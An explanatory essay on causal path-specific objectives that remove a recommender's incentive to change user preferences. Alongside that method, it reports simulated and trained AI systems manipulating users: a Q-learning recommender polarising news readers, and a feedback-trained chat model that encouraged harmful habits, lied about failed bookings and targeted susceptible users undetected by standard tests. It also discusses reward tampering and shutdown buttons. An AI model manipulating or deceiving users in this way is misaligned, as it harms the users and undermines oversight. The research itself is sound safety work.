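# Causal-path methods for stopping a recommender from using preference change to reach its objective

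## How a recommender can profit from changing what its users want

A recommender chooses which items to show a user and learns from how the user responds. Video sites, social networks, shops and music services all use them. The operator trains the recommender to get as many responses as it can, mostly of kinds a machine can log, especially clicks and minutes watched. This usually leads it to show things the user already likes. But what people see also changes what they like, and some tastes are easier to serve than others. A recommender that shifts its users towards the easier tastes will get more clicks, and this can happen without anybody planning it.

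Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, proposed a way to remove that profit. Their method leaves the reward unchanged but scores each action as if users' preferences had developed as they would have under some default, so gains made by changing preferences don't count. They present it as a general method for training artificial agents, and one of their two test cases is a simulated recommender.

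### What a recommender optimises

The social network X says in the notes to its published code that a model predicts how likely a user is to engage with each candidate post, and that the post's final score is a weighted combination of those predictions. According to PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026), such predictions rank everything in the feed, instead of hand-engineered features.

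Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, model the value of engagement as $u_t^\top x_t$, where the vector $u_t$ holds the user's preferences at time $t$ and the vector $x_t$ describes the item the user picks. The recommender can increase this value by finding an $x$ that suits the user's current $u$, or by acting today so that tomorrow's $u$ suits the items in stock. Some preferences bring more engagement than others, since the catalogue may hold more material for one taste than for another, and a strong liking for one type of content brings more engagement than a neutral attitude. Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, add that it may be easier to predict what a more emotional user will click on. Engagement metrics don't measure changes in preference, so, as Carroll and colleagues point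 out, a system could completely overwrite a user's preferences and still score well, provided the user stayed engaged.

Whether a recommender gains from changing its users' tastes depends largely on how far ahead it optimises. A system that optimises only for the next click gains nothing from a taste that will raise engagement next week. A system that uses reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) to maximise long-term engagement does gain, and Carroll and colleagues describe a growing trend towards such systems, with notable work from YouTube and Meta. X's description of its recommender, which scores each post separately, seems closer to the first kind. Still, a company that kept whichever version of its ranker raised engagement over several months would be selecting for long-term effects.

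### Cats and pandas

In a toy example from the online discussion of these methods, a recommender picks five posts in advance and shows them one after another. Users see the next post if they click and leave if they don't. They click a cat post with probability 0.5. They click a first panda post with probability 0.4, but anyone who clicks it changes their opinion of pandas and clicks every later panda post.

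With five cat posts, the expected number of clicks is

$$0.5 + 0.5^2 + 0.5^3 + 0.5^4 + 0.5^5 \approx 0.969.$$

With five panda posts, 40 percent of users click all five and the rest click none, for an average of $0.4 \times 5 = 2.0$ clicks per user. Mixing does not help, since one cat post followed by four panda posts averages 1.3 clicks. So a recommender that maximises clicks shows pandas, even though 60 percent of users leave at the first one.

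The pandas' advantage comes entirely from the change in the user's opinion. For a user whose opinion has not changed, a panda post is worse than a cat post, at 0.4 against 0.5. The result also depends on the horizon. A recommender that could show only one post would pick the cat, but with two posts the pandas already win, by 0.8 to 0.75.

Nobody minds a few more panda lovers. But put conspiracy videos in place of the pandas and the sums stay the same.

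The user's opinion changes by assumption in this example, but such a change would be much harder to establish from a real log of clicks. *Recommended Selves* (2026) draws on an argument the economist Amartya Sen made in the 1970s that an observer who sees a smoker light a cigarette cannot tell whether the smoker is enjoying a reward or feeling ashamed of having bought another pack. A recommender that learns only from behaviour has the same problem, because a user who prefers a video and a user whose attention it merely caught produce the same data. The paper also cites an experiment from research on digital addiction in which 78 percent of participants set binding limits and kept using them into the final weeks, even without an incentive. A jump from 0.4 to 1 could therefore reflect either a new fondness for pandas or a habit the user would rather not have.

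### Goal, means and side effect

Some recommenders are designed to change users' preferences. *Influential Recommender System* (2022) describes one that takes a user's viewing history and a target item and produces an "influence path", a sequence of items that starts from what the user already likes and leads by small steps to the target. Each step is meant to be appealing enough that the user does not lose patience. *Leveraging LLMs for Influence Path Planning in Proactive Recommendation* (2024) uses a language model to plan the path. The prompt forbids recommending the target immediately, sets a minimum path length and requires neighbouring items to be strongly related. The incentive to change preferences is explicit in the design of such systems, so no causal analysis is needed to find it. Removing that incentive would defeat the system's purpose, so an objection to the system has to be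 an objection to its goal.

In the panda example, preference change is a means to the recommender's objective. The operator asked for clicks and never mentioned opinions, but the recommender gets clicks by changing users' opinions.

The change may also be a side effect, which the recommender causes but which does not help it meet its objective. Suppose the cat posts also leave users with a dislike of dogs, but the catalogue contains no dog posts, so the dislike never affects a click. The recommender shows cat posts because users click on them. Everitt and colleagues state explicitly that there is no incentive to control the variable in such a case, even if every optimal policy pushes it the same way.

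Real cases are harder to classify. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned US users of X to the algorithmic or the chronological feed and paid them to stay on it for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023; 4,965 people finished. Among those previously on the chronological feed, switching the algorithm on raised engagement by 0.14 standard deviations. It also moved an index of attitudes to policy and current politics by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction, though party allegiance did not change. Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect. This seems to be partly because users keep following the conservative activist accounts they found through the algorithm.

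This is good evidence of influence, but the experiment measured a total effect, which is the whole difference that the feed made along every causal path. Engagement and opinions moved together, as they would if the changed opinions helped to produce the engagement, if they merely accompanied it, or if somebody at the company had wanted them changed.

The method of Farquhar and colleagues targets preference change as a means, and only that.

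### Why nobody simply writes a better reward

A designer could penalize the recommender for each user it converts to pandas, but would first have to decide that acquiring a liking for pandas is bad, and how bad. In the toy example, recommending pandas gets about 1.03 more clicks per user than recommending cats and converts 40 percent of users, so any penalty above roughly 2.6 clicks per convert makes cats the better choice. The designer would have to make the same judgment for every taste and political view that a feed might affect.

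Farquhar and colleagues argue that there may be no well-defined ethical ranking of the preferences people could have, or that it may be wrong to write one into a machine. They add that even if a ranking exists, we may not trust a recommender's designers to describe it. Leaving preferences out of the reward doesn't solve the problem. The click reward already leaves them out, but the recommender still has an incentive to change them because they affect what users click.

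They call a part of the world *delicate* when it is hard to write a reward for and easy to harm by deliberate influence. A user's preferences are the standard example. Everything else is *robust* state, which the agent may use as a means to its objective. In their simulated recommender, for instance, they treat users' loyalty to the platform as robust because they think a recommender may fairly earn loyalty by giving good service.

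### The remedy

To score an action, designers first work out how the user's preferences would have developed under a default, such as a recommender that picks items at random. They then count the clicks the action would get from a user with those preferences. The action therefore gets credit for suiting the user, but not for any extra clicks it gets by changing the user's preferences. Designers don't have to decide which preferences are good. Farquhar and colleagues call the resulting training objective a path-specific objective, and it gives the recommender no incentive to steer preferences in any direction.

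This is a weaker demand than keeping preferences where they are. *Towards Causal Foundations of Safe AI*, a set of tutorial slides by Carey, Fox and Everitt (2023), summarises impact measures, which penalise an agent for the changes it makes, as "(Try to) avoid change" and path-specific objectives as "Don't try to change". Carroll and colleagues take the first approach. They list some preference shifts that they trust and flag policies whose effects differ greatly from them, accepting that this will sometimes penalise a harmless policy. A recommender with a path-specific objective is not penalised in this way and may go on changing what people want, as long as it does not profit from doing so.

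Whether that is good enough depends on the users. Farquhar and colleagues call a delicate state *stable* if influence that is not aimed at it is unlikely to harm it. They compare such a state to a puzzle box, which opens easily when pressed in the right spots but not when handled at random or even used as a mallet. They suggest that political beliefs may be fairly stable in this sense, since most people can think for themselves while others try to influence them from many sides. In their own simulation, however, which assumes that users grow more interested in whatever they see, preferences drifted even under a recommender that chose completely at random.

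### The causal vocabulary

The phrase "as if preferences had developed otherwise" needs an exact meaning. Farquhar and colleagues take theirs from Judea Pearl's theory of causality, as Everitt and colleagues adapted it for the study of agents. Carey and colleagues explain that A causes B, in this sense, if changing A from outside would also change B.

A *structural causal model* consists of variables and, for each variable, a function that computes its value from its direct causes and a chance term. All the randomness sits in the chance terms, which are independent of one another, and the functions never run in a circle. Four variables are enough for cats and pandas:

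- $D$, the posts: all cats or all pandas.
- $C$, whether the user clicks the first post.
- $O$, the user's opinion of pandas after the first post: cold or warm.
- $U$, the total number of clicks.

In this example, the chance terms are rolls of a ten-sided die, and each user rolls once per post. The user clicks a cat post on a roll of 5 or less. A user who is cold towards pandas clicks a panda post on 4 or less, and a warm user clicks it on any roll. The first roll feeds into $C$ and the other four into $U$. $O$ turns warm exactly when the first post is a panda and the user clicks it. One user, for example, rolls 3, 5, 7, 2 and 9.

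An *intervention*, written $do(D = \text{pandas})$, replaces one variable's function with a constant and leaves the other functions unchanged. This differs from looking at the users who saw pandas, because the operator may have shown pandas to people who already liked them.

A *potential response* is the value that a variable would take under an intervention. For this user, $U_{\text{cats}} = 2$, because the rolls of 3 and 5 are low enough for a click and the 7 is not. $U_{\text{pandas}} = 5$, because the roll of 3 leads to a click on the first panda, and the rolls no longer matter after that. The rolls are the same in both cases, so this compares the user with themselves.

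A *nested potential response* puts one such "would have been" inside another. $U_{\text{pandas},\,O_{\text{cats}}}$ is the number of clicks there would have been if the posts had been pandas but the user's opinion had been what it would have been under cats. The user still clicks the 3, but the opinion stays cold, so the 5 is now too high and the user leaves after 1 click. Pandas get 5 clicks to cats' 2 when the opinion can change, but only 1 when it stays where cats would have left it. No actual user goes through this last case, because clicking the first panda warms people to pandas, so it has to be calculated from a model.

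A *causal influence diagram* is a graph of the structure, with an arrow from each direct cause to its effect. Some nodes are marked as an agent's decisions and others as its utility. A decision node has no function until it is given a policy, which is a rule for choosing. With a policy in place, the diagram becomes an ordinary structural causal model. Arrows into a decision show what the agent knows when it chooses. The decision here has none, because the recommender picks all five posts in advance. The arrows run from $D$ to $C$, $O$ and $U$, from $C$ to $O$ and $U$, and from $O$ to $U$.

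One path in this graph runs from the posts to the user's opinion and then to the clicks. The recommender has an *instrumental control incentive* on the opinion if it can change its utility by influencing what the user thinks of pandas, and it can have this incentive only if such a path exists. If the arrow from $O$ to $U$ were removed, panda posts would still make people like pandas more, but only as a side effect.

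## Checking whether a recommender has an incentive to change preferences

An analyst can look for this incentive before anyone has trained the recommender, by drawing what affects what. There are four steps:

1. Write down the recommender's decision, such as one post, a page of posts or a rule for choosing posts.
2. Write down the reward, including how far into the future it counts clicks.
3. Write down whatever recommendations might change about the user, whether or not the platform records it.
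4. Draw an arrow from each item to whatever it directly affects. Then look for a path that follows the arrows from the decision through the user's preferences to the reward.

A recommender can have an incentive to change users' preferences only if a causal path runs from its recommendations through those preferences to its objective, though such a path does not guarantee the incentive.

Everitt and colleagues draw the diagram for a system that chooses which posts to show a user and has the user's clicks as its utility. The system's only information about the user is a model of the user's original opinions. The posts and the original opinions shape the user's influenced opinions, and the clicks depend on both the influenced opinions and the posts. One path runs directly from the posts to the clicks, and another runs through the influenced opinions. Because of the second path, the system may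 have an incentive to change the user's opinions. The original opinions and the model of them also affect the clicks, so the system might do better if it could choose them. But no arrow leads from the posts to either, so the system can't have an incentive to control them through its posts.

The test also works on a proposed redesign. Everitt and colleagues suggest training a model of the user's preferences separately and rewarding the system for the clicks that this model predicts. The diagram then has no arrow from the influenced opinions to the reward, but the system still has an incentive to pick posts that the user will like.

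### Preferences that the log leaves out

The third step is easy to get wrong because engineers may include only the variables in the recommender's log. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) examines designs for which such a diagram would miss the user's preferences. In these designs, the recommender represents the user mainly by a record of how recent recommendations went, and the reward depends on how that record changes. If the diagram contains only recommendations, records and rewards, every path to the reward runs through recorded clicks, which looks harmless because the designers want clicks.

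Now suppose two students, Alice and Bob, have clicked the same three articles about student politics. Alice is interested in politics, but Bob clicked because his friends were in the cover photos. Alice is therefore more likely to click an article about federal politics, even though their records are identical. Users' interests affect their clicks in ways the record doesn't capture, and what users read can change those interests. Adding a node for the user's interests to the diagram creates a new path from today's recommendation to tomorrow's interests to later clicks.

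A diagram without a dangerous path is reassuring only if the list it was drawn from was complete. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that their method requires knowing the causal relationships, but add that many of these follow from the designers' own choices about the system. Knowing those choices helps designers draw the arrows into the reward, but is much less help with the arrows into a user's mind.

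### The definition

The path test rests on a definition that Everitt and colleagues state for a diagram together with its functions and chance terms. Let $U$ be the total utility, $k$ what the agent knows when it decides, and $d$ some decision it could have taken. The agent has an instrumental control incentive on a variable $X$ if, for every optimal policy $\pi^*$,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U \mid k] \neq \mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[U_{X_d} \mid k].$$

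The left-hand side is the agent's expected utility under its best policy. The right-hand side is a nested potential response, in which the agent still follows its best policy but $X$ takes the value it would have had under $d$. If the two sides differ, the agent's influence on $X$ affects its utility.

In the example of cats and pandas, the best policy is five pandas, for an average of 2.0 clicks. Let $X$ be the user's opinion of pandas and $d$ five cats. The user then sees five pandas but stays cold towards them, which gives

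$$0.4 + 0.4^2 + 0.4^3 + 0.4^4 + 0.4^5 \approx 0.66.$$

Pandas get 2.0 clicks when users' opinion changes and 0.66 when users stay cold, so the recommender has an instrumental control incentive on the opinion. Without the change of opinion, pandas get 0.31 fewer clicks than cats. The change adds 1.34 clicks, so pandas beat cats by 1.03.

The definition has a "not equal" sign, so it covers losses as well as gains. A recommender that would lose clicks if a football fan's interest faded has an incentive to influence that interest, even if it only maintains it.

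### What the graph can prove

Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram *admits* an instrumental control incentive on $X$ if and only if it has a directed path from the decision through $X$ to a utility node. "Admits" means that at least one set of functions and probabilities that fits the arrows would produce the incentive.

The incentive can exist only if a path runs from the decision through $X$ to the utility. Without one, either the decision can't change $X$ or $X$ can't change the utility, so giving $X$ the value it would have had under another decision leaves the utility the same, whatever functions relate the variables. Conversely, for any diagram with such a path, Everitt and colleagues construct functions that create the incentive. A real system may have different functions, so a path shows only that an incentive is possible.

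Suppose, for instance, that users clicked cat posts with probability 0.9 instead of 0.5. Five cat posts would then average about 3.69 clicks, and the recommender would show cats. Its clicks would not depend on what users think of pandas, so it would have no incentive to change that opinion, even though the diagram would still contain every arrow. The graph also doesn't show how strong an incentive is, as Everitt and colleagues point out. To determine the strength, the analyst needs estimates of how much recommendations change preferences and how much preferences affect clicks.

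The graph does, however, show the reward's horizon. If the recommender shows only one post, no click comes after the change of opinion. The graph then has no arrow from opinion to clicks, so the recommender has no incentive to change the opinion.

Two other sources of preference change need separate checks. How a company trains and selects its models can create incentives that a diagram of the reward doesn't show. An optimal recommender may also have an "impact incentive", meaning it will affect preferences whether or not it gains by doing so.

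### A feed makes many decisions

The definition and the theorem cover a single decision, but a feed makes a new one whenever the user scrolls. One solution is to treat the choice of a whole policy as the decision. Farquhar and colleagues need to score separate actions, so they instead assume, when evaluating one action, that the agent will afterwards follow the policy it currently expects to follow. Later recommendations then become ordinary nodes with known functions, leaving only one decision.

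The result can depend on the recommender's later policy. Suppose the recommender is choosing the first of five posts. If it will show pandas afterwards, showing a panda now leads to 2.0 clicks and showing a cat leads to 1.3, because a user who comes to like pandas early clicks every later post. If it will show cats afterwards, a panda now leads to about 0.78 clicks and a cat to 0.97, because liking pandas doesn't affect later clicks. An incentive to change preferences can therefore appear partway through training, once the later policy has changed enough for a new preference to lead to more clicks.

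### Incentive and intention

Farquhar and colleagues describe an agent without this incentive as one that does not intend to use the delicate state. They take the idea from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (2018). Roughly, a person who acts in order to affect an outcome would not have acted that way if the action had no effect on it. The test is to fix the outcome at the value the action would have given it and see whether some alternative action becomes at least as good. If one does, and fixing a smaller set of outcomes would not have been enough, the agent intended to affect that outcome.

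Whether the recommender intends to change users' opinion depends on which alternatives the analyst considers, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner stress. Suppose the only alternative to the pandas is five cats. Even if every user were sure to end up with the opinion that the first panda would have given them, the cats would average only 0.97 clicks, compared with 2.0 for the pandas. By this definition, the recommender does not intend to change the opinion. Now add the alternative of one cat followed by four pandas, which normally averages 1.3 clicks. With the opinion assured, 40 percent of users click all five posts and another 10 percent click at least the cat, for an average of at least 2.1. This alternative now does better than starting with a panda, so the recommender did intend to change the opinion. The instrumental control incentive is present in both cases.

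*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) refines the definition so that it picks out particular outcomes. In one example, a recommender maximises watching, and its users sometimes fall asleep with the app running. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's second definition, which covers intending to bring about a specific result, this recommender intends people to "watch" only by falling asleep, because that is the best result it could get. Ward and colleagues count an outcome as intended only if the agent believes it can affect that outcome, which excludes users falling asleep.

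They also prove that their notion of intention has the same graphical criterion as the instrumental control incentive, so a designer who removes every path through preferences removes both. Intention concerns an agent's reasons for the policy it chose, while the incentive concerns what optimal policies can gain or lose, so a badly trained recommender could face the incentive and never act on it.

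Ward and colleagues also propose a behavioural test, which is to guarantee an outcome and see whether the system changes what it does. When they told GPT-4 to make a user say "banana", it stopped trying once the user had said the word. The test can give the wrong result, though. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. The extra sentence may just have alerted GPT-4 to what it was translating, but a naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user.

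### Do learning systems act on the incentive?

Kasirzadeh and Evans distinguish between having an incentive to change preferences and acting on it. They say a recommender *exploits* the incentive if, in some situation, it makes a different recommendation from the one it would have learned to make if recommendations had no effect on preferences.

A simulation of political news tested whether a recommender would change users' preferences to get more clicks. The recommender makes 30 recommendations to a user, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and earns one point per click. Of the five kinds of user, the "strong left" user starts out clicking left-wing articles with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.1, while the centrist clicks centrist articles with probability 0.4 and the others with probability 0.2. Whenever left-wing or right-wing users see an article from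 the opposing side, they become more likely to click articles from their own, up to a probability of 0.75. The recommender's only inputs are how many articles it has shown from each source and how many the user clicked. It learns by Q-learning, a reinforcement-learning method that estimates the long-term value of each action in each situation.

Kasirzadeh and Evans then ran the trained recommender 10,000 times with each user. With left-wing users, it showed mostly left-wing and centrist articles in the first quarter of each run, which let it identify the kind of user. In the second quarter it showed mainly right-wing articles, which these users rarely clicked. By the second half these users leaned further left, and it showed them mainly left-wing articles. It did the reverse with right-wing users. It showed centrist articles to the centrist user, whom it could not polarise. It followed the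 same three stages with four kinds of user that were not in its training.

Showing the strong left user seven right-wing articles loses the recommender about two clicks. But if those articles raise the probability of a left-wing click from 0.4 to the ceiling of 0.75, the last 15 articles bring in about five extra clicks, for a net gain of about three.

Kasirzadeh and Evans programmed the simulated users to polarise, drawing on research which found that exposure to opposing views can polarise people on social media. They chose a simple form of Q-learning that provably converges on the best policy. The simulation is therefore good evidence that a competent learner will use such an effect if there is one, but not of how large the effect is on a real platform.

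A crude comparison policy earned similar rewards by picking articles at random for the first third and then staying with whichever source had done best. Kasirzadeh and Evans conclude that a recommender could do about as well without exploiting its users. That conclusion may be too favourable to the comparison policy, because about a third of its random articles would also have come from the opposing side and polarised the user.

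In a related experiment, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) trained Meta's chat model Llama-3-8B-Instruct on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from simulated users. The conversations had about 128,000 different openings and covered personal problems, travel bookings, advice on risky actions and political questions. Within a few rounds of training, the model was encouraging users' harmful habits and lying about failed bookings. Larger models, of up to 27 billion parameters, also became more harmful.

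In the conversations about personal problems, Williams and colleagues then made only 2 percent of users susceptible, meaning they rewarded harmful encouragement. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and gave them harmful encouragement, while giving everyone else suitable advice. Mixing in safety training did little to stop this, even at 75 percent of the data. Standard tests for flattery and toxicity did not detect the change in the model trained with 2 percent susceptible users.

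Much of this exploits users as they are rather than changing their preferences. The conversations about personal problems and politics ended after one reply, so the model could not gain a later rating from a user it had altered. The advice setting comes closer to preference change. The user is undecided about, say, trying a cigarette, and the model's message affects the choice. A user who goes ahead has a good experience and may rate the rest of the conversation more highly. This creates a path from the model's message through the user to the reward, and the model learned to leave out the drawbacks of smoking. Williams and colleagues call this setting unrealistic.

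Training over as many as ten steps did not make the model noticeably more harmful than training over one or two. The researchers attribute this to unstable training, and expect manipulation to become more effective as methods for training over long horizons improve.

### Deployed recommenders with long horizons

Papers from 2025 and 2026 show such methods in use on some very large platforms, but the methods are not yet the norm. *Impatient Bandits* (2025) says that recommenders in the industry commonly predict whether a user will briefly engage with an item, then show the item most likely to get that engagement.

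YouTube was a well-known early exception. Its researchers described a reinforcement-learning system in 2019 that, according to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), was one of many nominating videos for a separate model to rank and was judged by the time users spent watching. *RecoMind* (2025) reports a test on 40 million users of a video platform in which reinforcement learning ranked the videos itself. Compared with a policy that looked one step ahead, it increased the number of videos watched by 8.85 percent and the number watched for at least ten seconds by 15.81 percent. In an evaluation on logged data, *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval using REINFORCE with Multi-Step Off-Policy Correction* (2026) also found an advantage for optimising whole sessions. A session is a short horizon, but two posts were enough in the panda example.

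*Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems* (2025) describes a system with a longer horizon at Kuaishou, a Chinese video company. The system learns the long-run value of bringing a user and an author together. Kuaishou ran it for 20 percent of users on a live-streaming feed from July to October 2024, to increase revenue. The company then ran it until December on its short-video feed, where average watch time rose by 0.131 percent and weekly retention by 0.021 percent. These changes are tiny, but the paper equates a 0.02 percent gain in retention with millions of additional active users.

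Pinterest has tried to increase return visits. *Save, Revisit, Retain* (2025) reports a two-month test in 2025, with about 12 million users in each group, of a model trained to predict whether people would come back to posts they had saved. The model raised clicks on such posts by 0.95 to 1.42 percent. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) reports that by July 2026 Pinterest was using rewards based on behaviour within a session that predicts whether the user will return, and had deployed them on its home feed, related posts, search and notifications. The system doesn't have to wait weeks for these rewards, but a change in the user's tastes could still raise them.

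The path through the user is most explicit in work at Spotify on listening that unfolds over months, which *Impatient Bandits* also describes. The designers hypothesize that recommendations contribute to long-term satisfaction by helping users form recurring habits with particular items. They train a "stickiness" model to forecast how strong a habit will become, and use the forecast to value recommendations. The path from recommendation to habit to reward is therefore part of the design. A listener may be glad of the habit, and may have had the taste all along, but listening figures alone can't show whether either is true.

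## Writing an objective that ignores gains made through preference change

Once an analyst has found a path from recommendations through preferences to the reward, the designer can try to write an objective that leaves out that path. The objective still has to favour posts that suit the user, so the designer can't remove preferences from the calculation altogether.

### A rule for a single decision

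Taylor and Olah (2016), in *Maximizing a quantity while ignoring effect through some channel*, proposed a rule for ignoring gains made through a chosen channel when a system makes a single decision. Their motivating case is an AI system that maximises a reward signal and could rewrite the program that computes it. They wanted the system to pursue the signal but ignore any gain from rewriting the program.

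Let $A$ be the system's action, $B$ the thing through which effects shouldn't count (here the program), and $C$ the outcome, with utility $U(C)$. The system picks its action at random from a distribution $d$, which may put all its weight on one action. To see whether another distribution $d'$ would be better, Taylor and Olah draw two actions, $A$ from $d$ and $A'$ from $d'$. They let $A$ determine $B$ and let $A'$ have all the other effects:

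$$v_d(d') = \mathbb{E}_{A\sim d,\; A'\sim d',\; B\sim P(B\mid do(A)),\; C\sim P(C\mid do(A'),\,do(B))}\,[U(C)].$$

The distribution $d$ is optimal if no $d'$ has a higher value. Since $B$ depends only on $d$, no candidate $d'$ can raise its value by changing $B$.

A reader of the post gave a counterexample. The system outputs 0 or 1, an opponent sees the output and copies it, and the system scores 1 if the two numbers differ. Its true utility is always 0 because the numbers always match. If $B$ is the opponent's number, the optimal policy under the rule is to toss a fair coin, which gives the modified objective an expected value of 0.5. This is because the modified objective compares the system's number with the opponent's copy of a separate toss, and the two tosses differ half the time.

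One of Taylor and Olah's own examples has the same feature. A system can shut down at once, press its own shutdown button and then shut down, make ten paperclips (after which humans press the button), or destroy the button and make nine. If nobody presses the button, the utility is the number of paperclips. If the button is pressed, the utility is 10 if the system shut down at once, 5 if it pressed the button itself, and 0 otherwise. The only solution is to shut down at once half the time and make ten paperclips the other half. The rule assigns this a value of 5, but the actual utility is always 0, because nobody presses the button when the system shuts down without making paperclips, and humans do press it when the system makes ten.

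Some gap of this kind is unavoidable, because an objective that ignores a real effect can't predict results that depend on it. An operator who trains a recommender this way therefore can't rely on the objective's value to forecast clicks.

A bigger problem for recommenders is that $B$ depends on what the system already does. Suppose a recommender shows everyone pandas, and 40 percent of users warm to them as a result. The rule takes that share as given, so five pandas are worth $0.4 \times 2.0 + 0.6 \times 0.66 \approx 1.20$ clicks, compared with 0.97 for five cats, and the recommender keeps showing pandas. If it shows everyone cats instead, no users have warmed to pandas, so five pandas are worth only 0.66 clicks and it keeps showing cats. Both policies are optimal under the rule, and the outcome could depend on where training started.

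### A separate default

A reply to the post, *A brief note on factoring out certain variables*, suggested taking $B$ from a separate distribution that the system does not optimise. This amounts to cutting the arrow from the action to $B$. If the separate distribution assumes that users saw cats, then showing cats scores highest, whatever the recommender was showing before.

One commenter objected that such a distribution might describe the real situation badly. For example, if random actions never led humans to press a shutdown button, a system that used random actions as its default would assign a very low probability to anyone pressing it, and would make no effort to check.

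Another commenter found a loophole in the reply's formula, which conditions on the value of $B$, whereas Taylor and Olah set $B$ by intervention. Suppose the system buys a lottery ticket and arranges to press the button if the ticket loses. The ticket has won in every case where the button stays unpressed, so the system gets credit under the formula for winning. Taylor and Olah's version doesn't have this loophole because setting $B$ by intervention doesn't affect the lottery.

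Someone working from a click log could make the same mistake. Among users who saw five pandas and stayed cold towards them, the average number of clicks is 0, because everyone who clicked the first panda warmed to pandas. If we instead set every user's opinion to cold, the average is 0.66. The objective should use this second figure, which isn't in the log.

Another example from the discussion shows how Taylor and Olah's rule can make a system ignore evidence. The system sees a coin land, then makes either a paperclip or a staple. Someone presses a button if the coin landed heads. Paperclips have value only if the button is pressed, and staples only if it isn't, so the system should make a paperclip on heads and a staple on tails. But the rule samples the button's state independently of the coin, so the system always makes whichever object is worth more. A recommender with this fault would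 ignore the available evidence of a user's tastes.

### Effects along chosen paths

The objective therefore needs a default that is independent of the recommender's own choice but still concerns the particular user in front of it. Pearl (2001), in *Direct and Indirect Effects*, supplies the tool. One of his examples is a contraceptive pill that may cause thrombosis. Pregnancy can cause thrombosis too, and the pill prevents pregnancies, so the total effect on thrombosis mixes a possible harm with a benefit. To isolate the harm, Pearl would compare each woman with and without the pill, while in both cases she becomes pregnant or not as she would have without it. With $x$ for taking the pill, $x^*$ for not taking it, $Z$ for pregnancy and $Y$ for thrombosis, the average *natural direct effect* is

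$$\mathbb{E}[Y_{x,\,Z_{x^*}}] - \mathbb{E}[Y_{x^*}].$$

The first term is a nested potential response of the same kind as "pandas, but with the opinion that cats would have left".

Pearl contrasts this with a *controlled* effect, which sets $Z$ to the same value for everyone, for instance by assuming that no woman becomes pregnant. For a feed, the controlled version would score posts as if every user had the same tastes. The natural version lets each user keep the tastes they would have had anyway, so a recommender can still tailor posts to each user.

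Pearl then extends the idea to any set of paths. An analyst chooses a new action, a reference action and the arrows along which the effect may travel. The analyst then computes each variable in causal order, using a cause's value under the new action if the arrow from it is permitted and its value under the reference action otherwise. The chance terms are the same throughout. The *path-specific effect* is the resulting outcome minus the outcome under the reference action.

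Pearl switches off individual arrows because holding a whole variable fixed can block effects the designer wants to keep. Suppose a good recommendation makes a user spend more time on the site. The extra time leads to more clicks, which the designer is willing to count, but it may also change the user's tastes. The designer can switch off the arrow from time to tastes and keep the one from time to clicks, whereas holding time fixed would block both effects.

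Keeping the chance terms the same also solves the coin problem. If the coin in front of the system shows heads, somebody would press the button under the default action too, and a paperclip scores higher.

### The path-specific objective

A feed makes many decisions, so Farquhar and colleagues apply Pearl's definition to a Markov decision process, a standard model of repeated choice in which the next state depends only on the current state and action. They split the state at time $t$ into a robust part $S_t$ and a delicate part $Z_t$. The agent sees both, takes action $A_t$ and receives reward $R_t$. For a feed, $Z_t$ would be the user's preferences.

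In the full diagram, $A_t$, $S_t$ and $Z_t$ can affect both $S_{t+1}$ and $Z_{t+1}$. Farquhar and colleagues remove the arrows into each later $Z$ from the action and from the robust state. Removing the arrows from the robust state matters because an action can also affect preferences indirectly, through that state. For example, a recommender might make a user more loyal, and the user's more frequent visits might then change what they like. Farquhar and colleagues keep the arrows from each $Z$ to the next $Z$, the robust state and the reward.

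Their *path-specific objective* for an action $a$ is

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = SE_{G'}(a,\bar a;\,\mathcal{U},\epsilon)_{\mathcal{M}_{\pi,\bar a}}.$$

$SE$ is Pearl's path-specific effect on the total reward $\mathcal{U}$, in a model $\mathcal{M}$ with chance terms $\epsilon$. The designer has to supply three inputs:

- $G'$, the diagram that contains only the permitted arrows.
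- $\bar a$, the default action.
- $\pi$, the policy that the recommender will supposedly follow after this decision.

Farquhar and colleagues then prove that, with the arrows into $Z$ removed, the objective reduces to something much simpler. Up to a constant,

$$\mathcal{U}^{G',\bar a}_{\pi,a}(\epsilon) = \mathcal{U}_{\pi,\,\mathbf{Z}_{\bar a},\,a}(\epsilon).$$

The right-hand side is the total reward if the recommender took action $a$ but preferences developed as they would have under $\bar a$. The constant appears because Pearl's effect is a difference from the default. Subtracting the same amount from every action's score doesn't change which action scores highest.

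In practice, scoring a recommendation takes four steps:

1. Start from the user's current preferences and everything else about the current state.
2. Forecast how the preferences would develop under the default.
3. Simulate the candidate recommendation and the ones that would follow it. Wherever the simulation calls for the user's preferences, put in the forecast from step 2.
4. Add up the clicks.

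The recommender makes the recommendation with the highest total.

Step 3 also applies to the simulated recommender's later choices. Suppose today's post would turn a user into a panda fan. The real recommender will detect the change tomorrow and adjust. But in the simulation that scores today's post, tomorrow's recommender is still choosing for a user who is uninterested in pandas. The score therefore excludes anything the recommender might later gain by responding to the new taste.

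### Why the incentive disappears

In the modified model, preferences are the same for every candidate action. Replacing them with the preferences from another decision does not change expected utility, so the recommender has no instrumental control incentive on them. The same conclusion follows from the graph, which no longer contains a path from the action to $Z$.

This holds only if the forecast in step 2 is independent of the action. Farquhar and colleagues insist that the forecast must not use anything the action affects, even indirectly. For instance, updating the forecast from the user's reaction to the new post would restore the incentive. They add that the usual guarantees that training will converge apply only if the default is also independent of the policy being trained. Taylor and Olah's rule takes its $B$ from the current policy, and as a result two different policies both counted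 as optimal in the panda example.

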